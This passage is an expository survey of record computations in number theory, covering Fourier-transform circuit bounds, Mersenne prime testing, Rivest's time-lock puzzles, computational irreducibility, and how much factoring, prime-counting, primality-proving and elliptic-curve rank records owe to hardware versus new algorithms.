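The bounds nearly match, so they settle the question for this model. They hold for every length N and for many number systems besides the complex numbers, as well as for the Walsh transform and for circuits that process many inputs at once.

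The square root in the upper bound comes from a new way to compute Walsh transforms. If a program processes many inputs together, with suitably shifted signs, it can obtain almost every result from a polynomial whose degree grows only like the square root of the number of axes. The few results that the polynomial gets wrong are known in advance, and the program corrects them separately.

The lower bound uses the fact that any small circuit would let us write a matrix as the sum of a low-rank matrix and one with few nonzero entries. For the Fourier transform, this is impossible unless the circuit has at least about N√(log N) gates.

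Both bounds have Lean proofs. Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan had rebuilt them on an Apple computer, which took about four hours. Ikesan found no unfinished steps or added axioms, and Lean's checker accepted the proofs again. Ikesan also changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3 as a test, and the comparison program correctly rejected the altered statement. The Lean files do not cover a corollary that gives the same exponent for multiplying polynomials.

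### What this could do for a Mersenne test

If the constants were the same, replacing the FFT with the best possible circuit would make a transform faster by a factor of log N ÷ √(log N) = √(log N). For the record prime, N is 7,864,320 words. Using base 2, as is usual for the FFT, log N is 22.9, so the transform would be 4.8 times faster. GIMPS's programs pack the words in pairs, which halves N and reduces the factor to 4.7.

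By the cube law, if squaring were 4.8 times as fast, the same effort would reach exponents 1.69 times as large, so GIMPS would have reached about 241 million instead of 143 million. At the 16-month doubling time that The Prime Pages inferred, hardware would provide the same speed-up in three years.

The exponent for computing time would stay at about 3, because the test would still need p squarings of a p-bit number. The possible gain also hardly grows with the size of the numbers. With ten times as many words, √(log N) rises only from 4.8 to 5.1. The FFT-based methods for zeta zeros could speed up by a similar factor at most, and a Goldbach check would not speed up because it does not multiply large numbers.

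Even the factor of 4.8 is only an upper limit, because the constants are probably not the same. OpenAI has not given explicit constants for its circuits or a working program. As Maier points out, the model does not count the work of preparing the constants inside the circuit, moving data or using memory. The preparation would matter little in a Mersenne test, which repeats the same transform 136 million times, but the data has to move at every squaring.

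On the RTX 4060, a cheap graphics card, the integer program described earlier moved about 375 megabytes per squaring. At 12 bytes per word, its data takes up about 50 megabytes, so the program moved all of it between the chip and memory seven or eight times. An ordinary FFT does several rounds of arithmetic each time the data is on the chip, so most of the factor log N requires no extra transfers. Since this card's memory was already running at nearly full speed, a circuit with fewer gates would help only if it also needed fewer transfers.

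The model also assumes exact arithmetic. Jacques Morgenstern proved in 1973 that a linear circuit for the Fourier transform needs about N log N gates if none of its constants is larger than 1 in absolute value. The FFT meets this condition, so any method that beats its growth rate has to use larger constants, which can magnify rounding errors. GIMPS's floating-point programs already have to limit their words to about 18 bits to avoid such errors. Shorter words would allow for more error, but the transform would be longer, which would use up some of the gain. The integer programs do not round, so they could use large constants safely, but they would still have to move the data.

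The prime-search programs therefore still use the FFT and its integer counterparts. A practical version would need a circuit that is small for inputs of around 8 million words, but the new proofs only describe how circuit size grows as N increases without limit.

### Faster code

AI has already made some number-theory searches faster by ordinary programming. American Citizen (2026) gives an example in *67x speed up using optimized C code*, an April 2026 post to a mailing list for users of the number-theory software PARI/GP. The post describes a search for a third Heron triangle whose sides are all perfect squares. A Heron triangle has whole-number sides and a whole-number area, like the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 and area 6. The search has to go through quadrillions of candidates.

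Claude translated the PARI/GP script into C, a language that usually runs much faster. Google's Gemini then found serious flaws in the translation and fixed them. In a test case, the running time fell from more than 32 seconds to 0.467 seconds, which the author reports as a 67-fold speed-up. Hardware that doubles in power every 16 months would take about eight years to achieve the same speed-up. Because the first translation was faulty, the author concluded that one should not trust AI implicitly.

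Most of this gain probably came from the change of language, so any good C programmer with enough time could have achieved it. A search can make such a gain only once, and GIMPS's programs have been past that stage for decades.

AI can still improve such programs. With Claude's help, Woltman and his colleagues made PRPLL 25% faster on one graphics card, which moves the frontier by 8%. Even if the new circuits had the same constants as the FFT, an ε of 0.003 would make a transform for the record prime only about 1% faster and move the frontier by 0.3%.

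## Is any of this work known to be unavoidable?

The Fourier-transform proof of November 2026 includes a lower bound, meaning a proven minimum amount of work. Results like this are rare. People who say that nothing can shorten a record computation usually mean that nobody knows a shortcut. Establishing that no shortcut exists requires a proof that covers every possible program, including those nobody has thought of. Wide agreement among experts is not enough, as the October 2026 result on multiplication showed.

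A program has to write out its answer, so a table of the smallest suitable prime for every even number up to 4·10^18 takes at least 2·10^18 steps. This argument gives no useful minimum for the main questions behind these records, because they have yes-or-no answers. The input can be short too. The exponent of M(136279841) is only 28 bits long, and no known theorem rules out a program that could determine in a second whether the number is prime.

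### The squaring chain

The best candidate for unavoidable work is the long chain of squarings in a Mersenne test, because cryptographers rely on the assumption that nobody can shorten a similar chain. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996), Rivest, Shamir and Wagner wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen time had passed. A short secret key would not work, because a thousand computers can try all the keys a thousand times as fast as one. They needed a calculation that extra machines could not speed up.

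They chose repeated squaring. The solver starts from a number a and squares it t times mod n, where n is the product of two large secret primes, q and r. The result unlocks the message.

Whoever set the puzzle can skip nearly all of this work. Let φ(n) = (q − 1)(r − 1). By Euler's extension of Fermat's little theorem, a^φ(n) = 1 mod n if a and n have no common factor, so adding a multiple of φ(n) to an exponent changes nothing. The setter therefore computes

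e = 2^t mod φ(n), and then a^e mod n.

The second step takes about as many squarings as n has bits, however large t is. With a 2,048-bit n and a t of 80 trillion, the setter needs only about 2,000 squarings.

Finding φ(n) without knowing q and r is as hard as factoring n. Rivest and colleagues knew of no other shortcut, but they did not prove that none exists. They wrote that repeated squaring "seems" to be intrinsically sequential, and that they knew no obvious way to parallelize it to any large degree.

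The PRP test of a Mersenne number is a chain of the same type, with a = 3, n = M(p) and t = p. The shortcut is useless here. Anyone who knows the factors of M(p) already knows that it is composite, and the shortcut would not save much anyway, because the chain has only as many squarings as the modulus has bits. Suppose M(p) is the product of two primes q and r. Then φ(M(p)) = M(p) − q − r + 1, and since 2^p = M(p) + 1,

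e = 2^p mod φ(M(p)) = q + r.

For M(11) = 23 × 89, e is 112, and 3^112 mod 2,047 is 929, which is also the result of squaring 3 eleven times mod 2,047. Raising 3 to the power q + r takes about as many squarings as there are bits in the larger factor. That number of bits is at least half of p, and it is close to p if the other factor is small.

If M(p) is prime, φ(M(p)) is M(p) − 1 = 2^p − 2. Dividing 2^p by this leaves a remainder of 2, so the chain of squarings reduces to 3² = 9, the result that counts as a pass in the PRP test. A program could use this shortcut to skip all 136 million squarings for the record prime, but only if the number were already known to be prime.

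### A puzzle meant to last 35 years

In April 1999 Ron Rivest set a puzzle called LCS35 for the 35th birthday of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Solving it would open a time capsule. The puzzle required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings modulo a 2,048-bit number, and Rivest meant it to take 35 years.

*Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions* explains how Rivest arrived at that number. He assumed a computer could do 3,000 squarings a second in 1999. At that speed, the puzzle would have taken about 840 years. But he expected computers to get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that, which would make them about 65 times as fast by 2034.

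Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the LCS35 puzzle on 15 April 2019. His computation took three years and three months, according to *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019). He used an ordinary Intel desktop processor and GMP, a free library for large-number arithmetic. A team called Cryptophage finished on 10 May after only two months, using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure.

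Neither solver had found a shortcut. In MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, Rivest said that the challenge of doing some 80 trillion squarings was still unbroken, but that each squaring needed far fewer resources than he had predicted. Fabrot's computer averaged about 780,000 squarings a second, which is about 14 times the speed Rivest had forecast for 2017 and four times his forecast for 2034.

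Fabrot (2019), in the mailing-list thread *GMP used during 3 and a half years to solve MIT's LCS35*, compared Rivest's starting speed with a test on hardware from 1999 and found it accurate to within roughly 10%. Rivest misjudged the growth in speed because he based his forecast on clock speeds, which he expected to reach about 10 GHz by 2012. Fabrot's processor ran at only 4 GHz but did far more per tick. It also handled 64 bits at a time instead of 32, so a 2,048-bit number took up 32 words instead of 64, and multiplying every word of one number by every word of another took a quarter as many steps.

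Better code also helped. Torbjörn Granlund, one of GMP's developers, ran one of Fabrot's tests on a Pentium 3 from late 1999. It took 6,460 seconds with an old version of GMP and 2,391 with a recent one (quoted by Trizen, 2019, in the same thread). Granlund (2019) reported 46 seconds on a 3.6 GHz Intel chip of the generation Fabrot had used. The code thus accounts for a factor of 2.7 and the chip for a factor of 52, which means a fifth of the speedup, on a logarithmic scale, came from software.

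Cryptophage's FPGA was another 20 times faster, at about 15 million squarings a second, because it did many parts of each squaring at once. It used a design by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabancı University. Jane Street's *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* describes the tricks behind this type of circuit. Normally a carry can travel the whole length of a number, as it does in 9,999 + 1. The circuit gives each word a spare bit, so a carry only has to reach the next word. It also replaces division by n with precomputed tables of remainders.

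Rivest and colleagues had allowed for a little parallel work inside each squaring, but the gain from it was larger than they seem to have expected. LCS35 did not disprove their assumption that the squarings must be done one after another, though it was a weak test. Few people attempted the puzzle, and Rivest had not known that anyone was working on it.

Rivest set a successor to LCS35 in 2019, with 2^56 squarings modulo a 3,072-bit number, and estimated that it would take 15 years to solve, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time-lock puzzle* (2019). It requires about 900 times as many squarings as LCS35. Even if squaring the longer numbers took no extra time, Cryptophage's machine would need 150 years.

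### What mathematicians have proved about the chain

The best evidence that the chain can't be shortened is a theorem by Rotem and Segev in *Generically Speeding-Up Repeated Squaring is Equivalent to Factoring*. It covers programs that can add, subtract, multiply, divide and compare numbers mod n but can't look at their digits. If factoring is hard, no such program can finish the chain in fewer than t successive operations, even with a great many processors, because any program that did could be turned into a fast way to factor n.

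Real programs can read digits, however, which can make a hard problem easy. Rotem and Segev mention the Jacobi symbol, a value of 1, −1 or 0 assigned to a pair of numbers. Computing it is as hard as factoring for a program that can't see digits, but easy for one that can. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly. The theorem also assumes that n is the product of two secret primes, so it doesn't cover Mersenne numbers.

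Parallel machines can shorten the chain slightly, at least in theory. *Modular exponentiation via the explicit Chinese remainder theorem* (Bernstein and Sorenson, 2007) gives a parallel algorithm that computes x^e mod m in time proportional to n ÷ log log n, where n is now the total number of bits in x, e and m. The algorithm stores a large number as its remainders modulo many small primes. Multiplying two numbers then only requires multiplying their remainders, and each processor can handle its own small prime without waiting for the others.

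In a Mersenne test, n is about 2p, so for large enough p this method takes fewer steps than the test has squarings. For the record prime, log log n is only 4.8 with base-2 logarithms. The number of processors grows as a power of n, and even n² would be 7·10^16 processors for that prime.

The proven minimum for a single squaring is tiny. Chips are built from logic gates that each combine two bits, and a circuit's depth is the number of gates a signal must pass through in sequence. *Lower bounds for the depth of modular squaring* proves that a circuit for squaring modulo any 2,048-bit number has a depth of at least 12. A depth of 11 is already necessary for one output bit to depend on 2,048 input bits, because each level of gates can at most double the number of bits that affect the result. If each gate took 10 picoseconds, a depth-12 circuit would solve LCS35 in under three hours. Nobody knows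 how to build such a circuit, but nobody has proved it impossible.

A proof that the squarings must happen one after another would set a minimum time for testing one number, but it would not limit the Mersenne search much, because GIMPS tests thousands of numbers at once and its progress depends on the total work. Pietrzak's short proofs spare the second tester most of the squarings, but someone still has to do all of them once for each number.

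Even if the chain is hard to compute, that would not imply that primality is hard to decide. The PRP test produces a remainder as long as M(p), but deciding primality requires only a yes or a no. For about two-thirds of prime exponents, GIMPS finds a factor and doesn't need the chain. For some exponents, a theorem gives the factor immediately. If p is greater than 3 and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and q = 2p + 1 is also prime, then q divides M(p). This is because q is then 7 mod 8, so 2 is a square mod q, and therefore 2^((q−1)/2) = 2^p = 1 mod q. For example, if p = 83, then q = 167, so 167 divides the 25-digit number M(83), which is therefore composite.

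This rule covers only a small share of exponents. General primality tests use other calculations, but for Mersenne numbers all the known ones are far slower than the Lucas–Lehmer test. They still matter because a proof that the work is unavoidable would have to rule out every possible test, not only faster versions of the current ones.

### Checking one number at a time

No theorem shows that people must check Goldbach's conjecture one even number at a time, and it is hard to see how to state such a theorem. If the conjecture is true, a program that just prints "no exceptions" gives the right answer for every limit. The purpose of the computation is to prove that answer correct, so the question is how short a proof can be. The record computation amounts to a proof with 2·10^18 cases, and nobody has shown that a proof up to the same limit needs anywhere near that many.

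Helfgott and Platt's ladder of primes for the odd Goldbach conjecture shows how much shorter a proof can be than checking each number separately, since each prime in the ladder dealt with about two quintillion odd numbers at once.

Some facts from the record computation would not follow from a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, such as the maximum of 9,781 for the smallest suitable prime. No one has proved that finding this maximum for even numbers up to N takes anything like N steps. Proving it would be extremely difficult, because it would also prove that P and NP are different, and so settle the open problem of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If P = NP, a program could find the maximum in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of digits in N.

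A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would answer the main question about the zeta zeros without computing them. Even without one, Turing's method lets a program count all the zeros below a given height without finding each one. But listing the heights of the first N zeros takes at least N steps, because the list has N entries.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it or do an equal amount of work. He developed the idea in the 1980s and made it a central theme of his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*.

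Wolfram's favorite examples are rows of black and white cells that change step by step. In Rule 30, each cell's new color depends on its current color and those of its two neighbors. Starting from a single black cell, the middle column soon looks random. The obvious way to find the color of its millionth cell is to run all the steps before it. Wolfram suspects that no other method is much faster, but he had no proof, and in 2019 he offered $10,000 to anyone who could settle a precise version of the question.

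Other processes look irreducible but can be predicted without running every step. In Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbors was black. Starting from a single black cell, this rule makes an intricate pattern, but after 1,024 steps exactly two cells are black, each 1,024 places from the start. The same is true for every power of two.

Wolfram's idea fits the squaring chain fairly well, since each result depends on the one before. But anyone who knows the factors of n can skip the chain, so whether it is irreducible depends on what the person running it knows. Moreover, a Mersenne test is run to learn whether M(p) is prime, and nobody needs the intermediate numbers to know that.

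The idea fits the other two computations poorly. They look like processes only because a program has to check the cases in some order. In a Goldbach check, the result for 98 has no effect on the result for 100, so a program could go through the even numbers in any order. The zeros don't develop from one another either.

A defender of the idea could reply that any such question can be turned into one about a process. For example, a program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop at the first exception to Goldbach's conjecture, so the conjecture is true exactly if the program never stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. Goldbach's conjecture may therefore be true but have no proof from the usual axioms of mathematics, in which case people could only confirm it up to some limit. Other theorems show that some problems do need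 a lot of work. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed how to construct problems that a computer can solve in about n³ steps but not in n².

Irreducible questions exist, but that doesn't mean any of these record computations is irreducible. Hartmanis and Stearns built their problems specifically to be hard. Even if Goldbach's conjecture had no proof, there might still be a quick way to confirm it up to any given limit.

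The defender's best argument is probably experience. The primes look random in many ways, and decades of work have revealed no pattern that predicts which exponents give Mersenne primes. A search has nothing to exploit if there is no pattern. But apparent randomness does not always rule out a shortcut. For example, it is possible to count the primes up to 100 without finding those above 10. Of the numbers from 1 to 100, 50 are divisible by 2, 33 by 3, 20 by 5 and 14 by 7. Subtracting these and correcting for the numbers subtracted more than once gives

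100 − 117 + 45 − 6 = 22.

These 22 numbers are 1 and the primes between 10 and 100. Leaving out 1 and adding 2, 3, 5 and 7 gives 25 primes. Refined versions of this method have counted the primes up to 10^29, far too many for any computer to find one by one.

Experience is still a reasonable guide to the near future, and it gives the most reason to think the work is unavoidable in the Mersenne search, where people want particular exponents and have looked hard for a rule. But until November 2026, experience would have suggested just as strongly that people could only ever check the zeta zeros up to some limit.

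## In other record computations, how much progress came from hardware and how much from ideas?

The answer differs among the three records covered so far. Chips and the code tuned to them account for nearly all the growth in the Mersenne search, whereas new methods account for about a third of the growth in the zeta-zero computations up to 2004. The Goldbach computations fall somewhere between, though nobody has separated the gains from faster chips and better code. Two studies cover much larger samples, and four more records in number theory help to explain why the answer varies.

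### Larger samples

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected results on chess and Go, factoring, physics simulations, industrial planning, machine learning and a standard type of logic puzzle. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, so ideas supplied about a third to a half of the progress on a logarithmic scale.

The cleanest data came from contests in which programs solved the same logic puzzles on fixed hardware. The programs became only 5–15% faster a year. For most other problems, Grace had to estimate hardware's contribution and subtract it from the total.

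The main weakness of this evidence is that people tend to report the algorithms that improved most. In one type of linear programming, a method for planning problems, algorithms became 3,300 times faster and hardware 1,600 times faster, but the algorithms then hardly improved between 2004 and 2011. Simulations of magnetic materials gained a factor of 10 million from algorithms and 1,000 from hardware between 1970 and 1995, but those figures come from a document that apparently aimed to win support for such simulations. Grace called the study a collection of first glances and advised readers to treat many of its figures as optimistic.

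In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) reduced this bias by taking problems from 57 textbooks. They found 113 families of algorithms, each for one problem, and traced their history through more than 1,137 papers. For each family, they calculated how many fewer steps a new algorithm needs at a given problem size. Replacing n² steps with n log n, for example, saves a factor of about 50,000 when n is a million. They compared the yearly gains with the growth in chip speed on a standard benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

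| Problem size n | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median algorithm family improved faster than hardware only once the problem size n reached about a trillion. Nearly half the families hardly improved at any size, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The first algorithm in those 14% often took exponential time, so part of the gain is measured against a program that nobody could have run on a large problem.

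The study counts only improvements in how running time grows as the input gets larger. Sherry and Thompson checked 65% of the families and found that constant factors had not generally become worse, so this choice does not inflate their results much. But it leaves out parallel programs, memory savings and speedups by a constant factor, so it would not count the short proofs that nearly doubled the throughput of GIMPS.

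In a 2024 paper, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for language models to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* quotes this estimate.

All these splits assume that hardware and ideas advance separately. The blog post *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* suggests that they may not, because researchers may always have plenty of ideas, most of which they can't explore until computers are fast enough. The history of factoring partly fits this account.

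### Factoring

GIMPS needs only the small factors of a Mersenne number, but RSA encryption depends on numbers that are the product of two large primes. In 1991 RSA Laboratories began publishing a list of such numbers as a factoring challenge. One of them, RSA-250, has 250 digits.

The main factoring methods look for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. With 2,047, 47² leaves a remainder of 162 and 64² leaves 2. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 324 = 18². So 47 × 64, which is 961 mod 2,047, has the same square as 18 mod 2,047. The difference between 961 and 18 is 943, which shares the factor 23 with 2,047.

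A program looks for remainders that have only small prime factors. Once it has enough, it uses linear algebra to pick out a set whose product is a square. In the *quadratic sieve*, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981, the remainders have about half as many digits as n. The *number field sieve*, which grew out of a 1988 idea of John Pollard's, also uses numbers built from the root of a polynomial, much as the proof of the Lucas–Lehmer test uses a + b√3. The program then needs two numbers to have only small prime factors, but for large n both are so much shorter than the quadratic sieve's remainders that this happens more often.

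The approximate numbers of steps are

quadratic sieve: e^√(ln n × ln ln n)

number field sieve: e^(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

The quadratic sieve is faster than the newer number field sieve for numbers of up to roughly 100 digits, which were the largest that computers could factor in 1988. Volunteers used the quadratic sieve to factor RSA-129 in 1994. Two years later, a team factored RSA-130 with the number field sieve, in about 15% of the time the quadratic sieve would have taken, according to Pomerance. The number field sieve thus began to set records only when hardware could handle numbers of that size.

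Fabrice Boudot and five colleagues factored RSA-250 in February 2020, also with the number field sieve. It took about 2,700 core-years on 2.1 GHz processors. By the two formulas, going from 130 to 250 digits multiplies the work by about 1 million with the number field sieve and by about 210 million with the quadratic sieve. Combined with the number field sieve's advantage at 130 digits, this means the quadratic sieve would have needed about 1,400 times as much computation for RSA-250, or almost 4 million core-years.

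Grace found that the largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year, but could not tell how much of this came from hardware, because the teams had also used about 10,000 times more processor time. A rough split is possible for the period from RSA-129 to RSA-250, using Grace's approximate conversion between old and new units of processor time:

- Processor time, measured in clock ticks, grew about 1,100-fold.
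- The change of method saved a factor of about 1,400.
- A factor of about 160 remains for chips that do more per tick and for better programs.

On a logarithmic scale, the change of method accounts for 37% of the growth. The formulas leave out factors that vary slowly with n, so the true share could be several percentage points higher or lower.

Boudot and colleagues computed a discrete logarithm with a 795-bit prime, which they expected to take 2.25 times as long as a 768-bit record from 2016. On the same type of hardware, it would have taken 25% less time than that record. Better programs and settings had therefore made the computation three times as fast in about three years.

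Progress has slowed since Grace's study. The record rose from 232 digits in December 2009 to 250 in February 2020, or 1.8 digits a year. Near 250 digits, ten times as much computing adds about 25 digits, so hardware that doubled in power every 16 months would have added more than 5 digits a year without any new ideas. The 2009 and 2020 computations used similar amounts of processor time, about 2,000 and 2,700 core-years, so the record rose more slowly than this mainly because nobody bought enough computing to match that rate.

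### Counting primes

The function π(x), the number of primes up to x, has a long list of record values at powers of ten. In February 2022 David Baugh and Kim Walisch reached

π(10^29) = 1,520,698,109,714,272,166,094,258,063.

A sieve running at the speed the Goldbach program reached on one i3 core near 10^18 would take about 9 trillion years to find these primes one by one. Baugh and Walisch instead used a *combinatorial* method, which counts the numbers that remain after removing the multiples of small primes, as in the earlier example of the 25 primes below 100. Ernst Meissel used an early version by hand in the nineteenth century. In modern versions, the number of steps grows like x^(2/3) ÷ (ln x)², which at x = 10^29 is about 20 trillion times smaller than x.

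The running time of the *analytic* method, which uses zeta zeros, grows only slightly faster than √x, so going ten times as far takes a little over three times as much work, compared with about 4.3 times for the combinatorial method. The analytic method held the record for a few years, with 10^24 in 2010 and 10^25 in 2013. Then Douglas Staple reached 10^26 with the combinatorial method in 2014, after reducing the memory it needs by a factor of about log x, an improvement that Sherry and Thompson's rules would exclude.

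The analytic method has been slower in practice because its theoretical advantage is smaller than the exponents suggest. At x = 10^29, x^(2/3) is 68,000 times as large as √x, but dividing by (ln x)² reduces the ratio to about 15. The analytic program must also compute many zeros to high precision, and each zero takes so much longer than a simple sieve step that the remaining advantage disappears. The analytic method should eventually be faster as x grows, but it has not been at any size that anyone has tried.

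Hardware has largely set the pace of the record for counting primes by combinatorial methods. In 1985, Jeffrey Lagarias, Victor Miller and Andrew Odlyzko reduced the exponent in the running time to about 2/3 and counted the primes up to 4·10^16. The record has since reached 10^29, which takes about 60 million times as much work by the modern formula, a doubling every 17 months. The rate inferred on the Prime Pages for the largest known primes is almost the same. Faster chips, better code and more machine time all contributed to this growth, but the exponent stayed the same for 37 years.

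### Proving that a general number is prime

The prime factors of N − 1 and N + 1 are usually too hard to find when N is a general number rather than a Mersenne number. *Elliptic curve primality proving* (ECPP) gets around this by providing many more numbers to factor. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Any two of its solutions mod N, called points, combine to give a third, and the number of points varies from curve to curve.

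To prove that a number N is prime, the program looks for an elliptic curve whose number of points modulo N is a product of small primes and one large number q that is probably prime. A short calculation with a point on the curve then shows that N is prime if q is. The program repeats the process with q, which is slightly smaller than N, until it reaches a number small enough to check directly. The list of curves is a certificate that other people can verify much faster than they could find it.

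Andreas Enge's *Primality record with ECPP* compares the last two records for elliptic-curve primality proofs, both for numbers whose digits are all 1. The first phase of a proof chooses the sequence of curves, and the second constructs them. In theory, the time for each phase grows as the fourth power of the number of digits, so the larger number should have taken 2.6 times as long.

| Phase | 86,453 digits | 109,297 digits | Actual ratio |
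|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the curves | 383 core-years | 87 core-years | 0.23 |
| Constructing them | 25 core-years | 133 core-years | 5.3 |
| Total | 408 core-years | 220 core-years | 0.54 |

The first phase took 4.4 times less processor time instead of 2.6 times more, a difference of a factor of about 11. Paul Underwood, who ran it, used a 2.9 GHz machine, while many of the earlier processors ran at about 2.35 GHz. Underwood also replaced the usual arithmetic library with gwnum, the FFT library from Prime95, which was about 1.6 times faster. Together, the higher clock speed and the faster library explain a factor of about 2.

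Enge traces much of the rest to the number of processors. The earlier computation ran on between 759 and 2,639 cores, and Underwood's ran on 64. With more cores, the program finds several suitable curves at each step and keeps the one that shrinks the number most. Each step of the earlier proof removed 96 bits on average, compared with 53 in the new one. But the program discards the other curves, so a run on more cores does more work in total, even though it finishes sooner.

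This saving in the first phase meant more work in the second. Underwood's sequence had 6,847 steps instead of 2,979, and each step needs its own curve. Allowing for the longer sequence raises the predicted ratio from 2.6 to 4.6, close to the actual 5.3. Over both phases, the computation beat the fourth-power prediction by a factor of 4.7, compared with 11 for the first phase alone.

Each phase took 21 months, compared with about four months for the previous record. The new record therefore came mainly from running the computation longer and using machines more efficiently, with some help from faster arithmetic. An earlier version of ECPP had already lowered the exponent in its running time from 5 to 4, and the exponent did not change between these two records. The next probable prime of this type has 270,343 digits. Enge estimates that proving it prime would take 37 times as long, or 66 years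 on the same equipment.

The proof of GRH in November 2026 provides another way to prove primality, but it is impractical. Using Eric Bach's theorem, the 109,297-digit number would need up to 127 billion tests. At half a minute each on one core, these would take about 120,000 core-years. The total time would grow roughly as the fourth power of the number of digits, so the method would not become competitive for larger numbers.

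### Elliptic curves with many independent points

Another record concerns points on elliptic curves whose coordinates are each a whole number or a fraction. One such point on y² = x³ − 2 is (3, 5). The tangent there meets the curve again at a point with x = 129/100, and further steps of this kind give infinitely many more. Every such point on this curve comes from (3, 5) in this way, so the curve's *rank* is 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and so on. Nobody knows whether the rank can be arbitrarily large.

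| Rank at least | Announced | Who |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2000 | Martin, McMillen |
| 28 | May 2006 | Elkies |
| 29 | August 2024 | Elkies, Klagsbrun |
| 30 | 20 August 2026 | Alpöge, Howell |
| 31 | 23 August 2026 | Alpöge, Howell |
| 32 | October 2026 | Elkies, Klagsbrun, Li |

A claimed rank record for an elliptic curve is easy to check. Andrej Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 points on the latest curve, and a computer can confirm that they are independent by calculating a determinant. Finding such a curve is the hard part, since an elliptic curve picked at random rarely has a high rank.

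Noam Elkies's idea was to search among curves whose rank is already high. *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell–Weil rank 17, I* (Elkies, 2026) describes the surface he constructed, which consists of elliptic curves, one for each value of a parameter t. All but a few of these curves automatically have at least 17 independent points, the most that any surface of this type can provide. Elkies then searched for values of t that give extra points. He found a curve of rank at least 25 on 21 April 2006, and by 1 May he had reached 28, with t = −9529/5471.

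Further searching of the same surface, with better hardware and code, raised the record by one in eighteen years, after the original idea had raised it by four in ten days. Zev Klagsbrun persuaded Elkies to resume the search in 2019 by offering computing power and fast code, according to Quanta Magazine (2024). Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) reports that the two found a curve with 12 independent points beyond the 17 that the surface supplies.

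Levent Alpöge, who later proved RH with Claude, and the cryptographer Ava Howell then brought AI into the search, using an unreleased version of Claude. They needed only a relatively simple prompt, according to Bischoff in *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*. Their curves of rank at least 30 and 31, listed as Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #273* and *curve #302*, have timestamps less than four days apart.

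Elkies confirmed that neither curve belongs to his family, and wrote on 25 August that Alpöge and Howell had not revealed their method. Much of the gain may have come from choosing a better place to search, but without details of the method or the computing time, outsiders can't tell how much came from that choice and how much from hardware.

AI may get slightly too much credit for rank 30. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (Costa and Lozano-Robledo, 2026) lists another curve of that rank, by Elkies and Klagsbrun, dated 2025. Elkies describes Alpöge and Howell's curve as the first one published. People then retook the record with the curve of rank at least 32 by Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li, which theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on 17 October.

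The 32 points prove only that the rank is at least 32. Showing that it is exactly 32 requires two unproven statements, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and a form of GRH that goes beyond the Dirichlet L-functions in Alpöge's proof. More computing can't replace either of them, because a failed search for a 33rd independent point does not rule one out.

### The gains side by side

Running time grows differently with problem size for each record, so the factors in this table are comparable only within a row. For factoring, the last column gives the gain from a slower-growing running time, because neither sieve's running time grows as a fixed power of the problem size.

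| Record | Hardware and machine time | Constant-factor gains | Cost-exponent gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring, 129 to 250 digits (1994–2020) | 1,100× in clock ticks | 160×, including chips that do more per tick | 1,400× from the number field sieve |
| Counting primes, 4·10^16 to 10^29 (1985–2022) | 60 million×, including better code | not known separately | none since 1985; 20 trillion× against listing the primes |
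| Primality proofs, 86,453 to 109,297 digits (first phase) | 1.2× from clock speed, with 4.4× less processor time | 1.6× from arithmetic; nearly 6× more, largely from using fewer cores | none; an earlier change lowered the exponent from 5 to 4 |
| Elliptic curves, rank 28 to 32 (2006–2026) | not published | not published | no known cost formula; searching outside Elkies's family may have helped |
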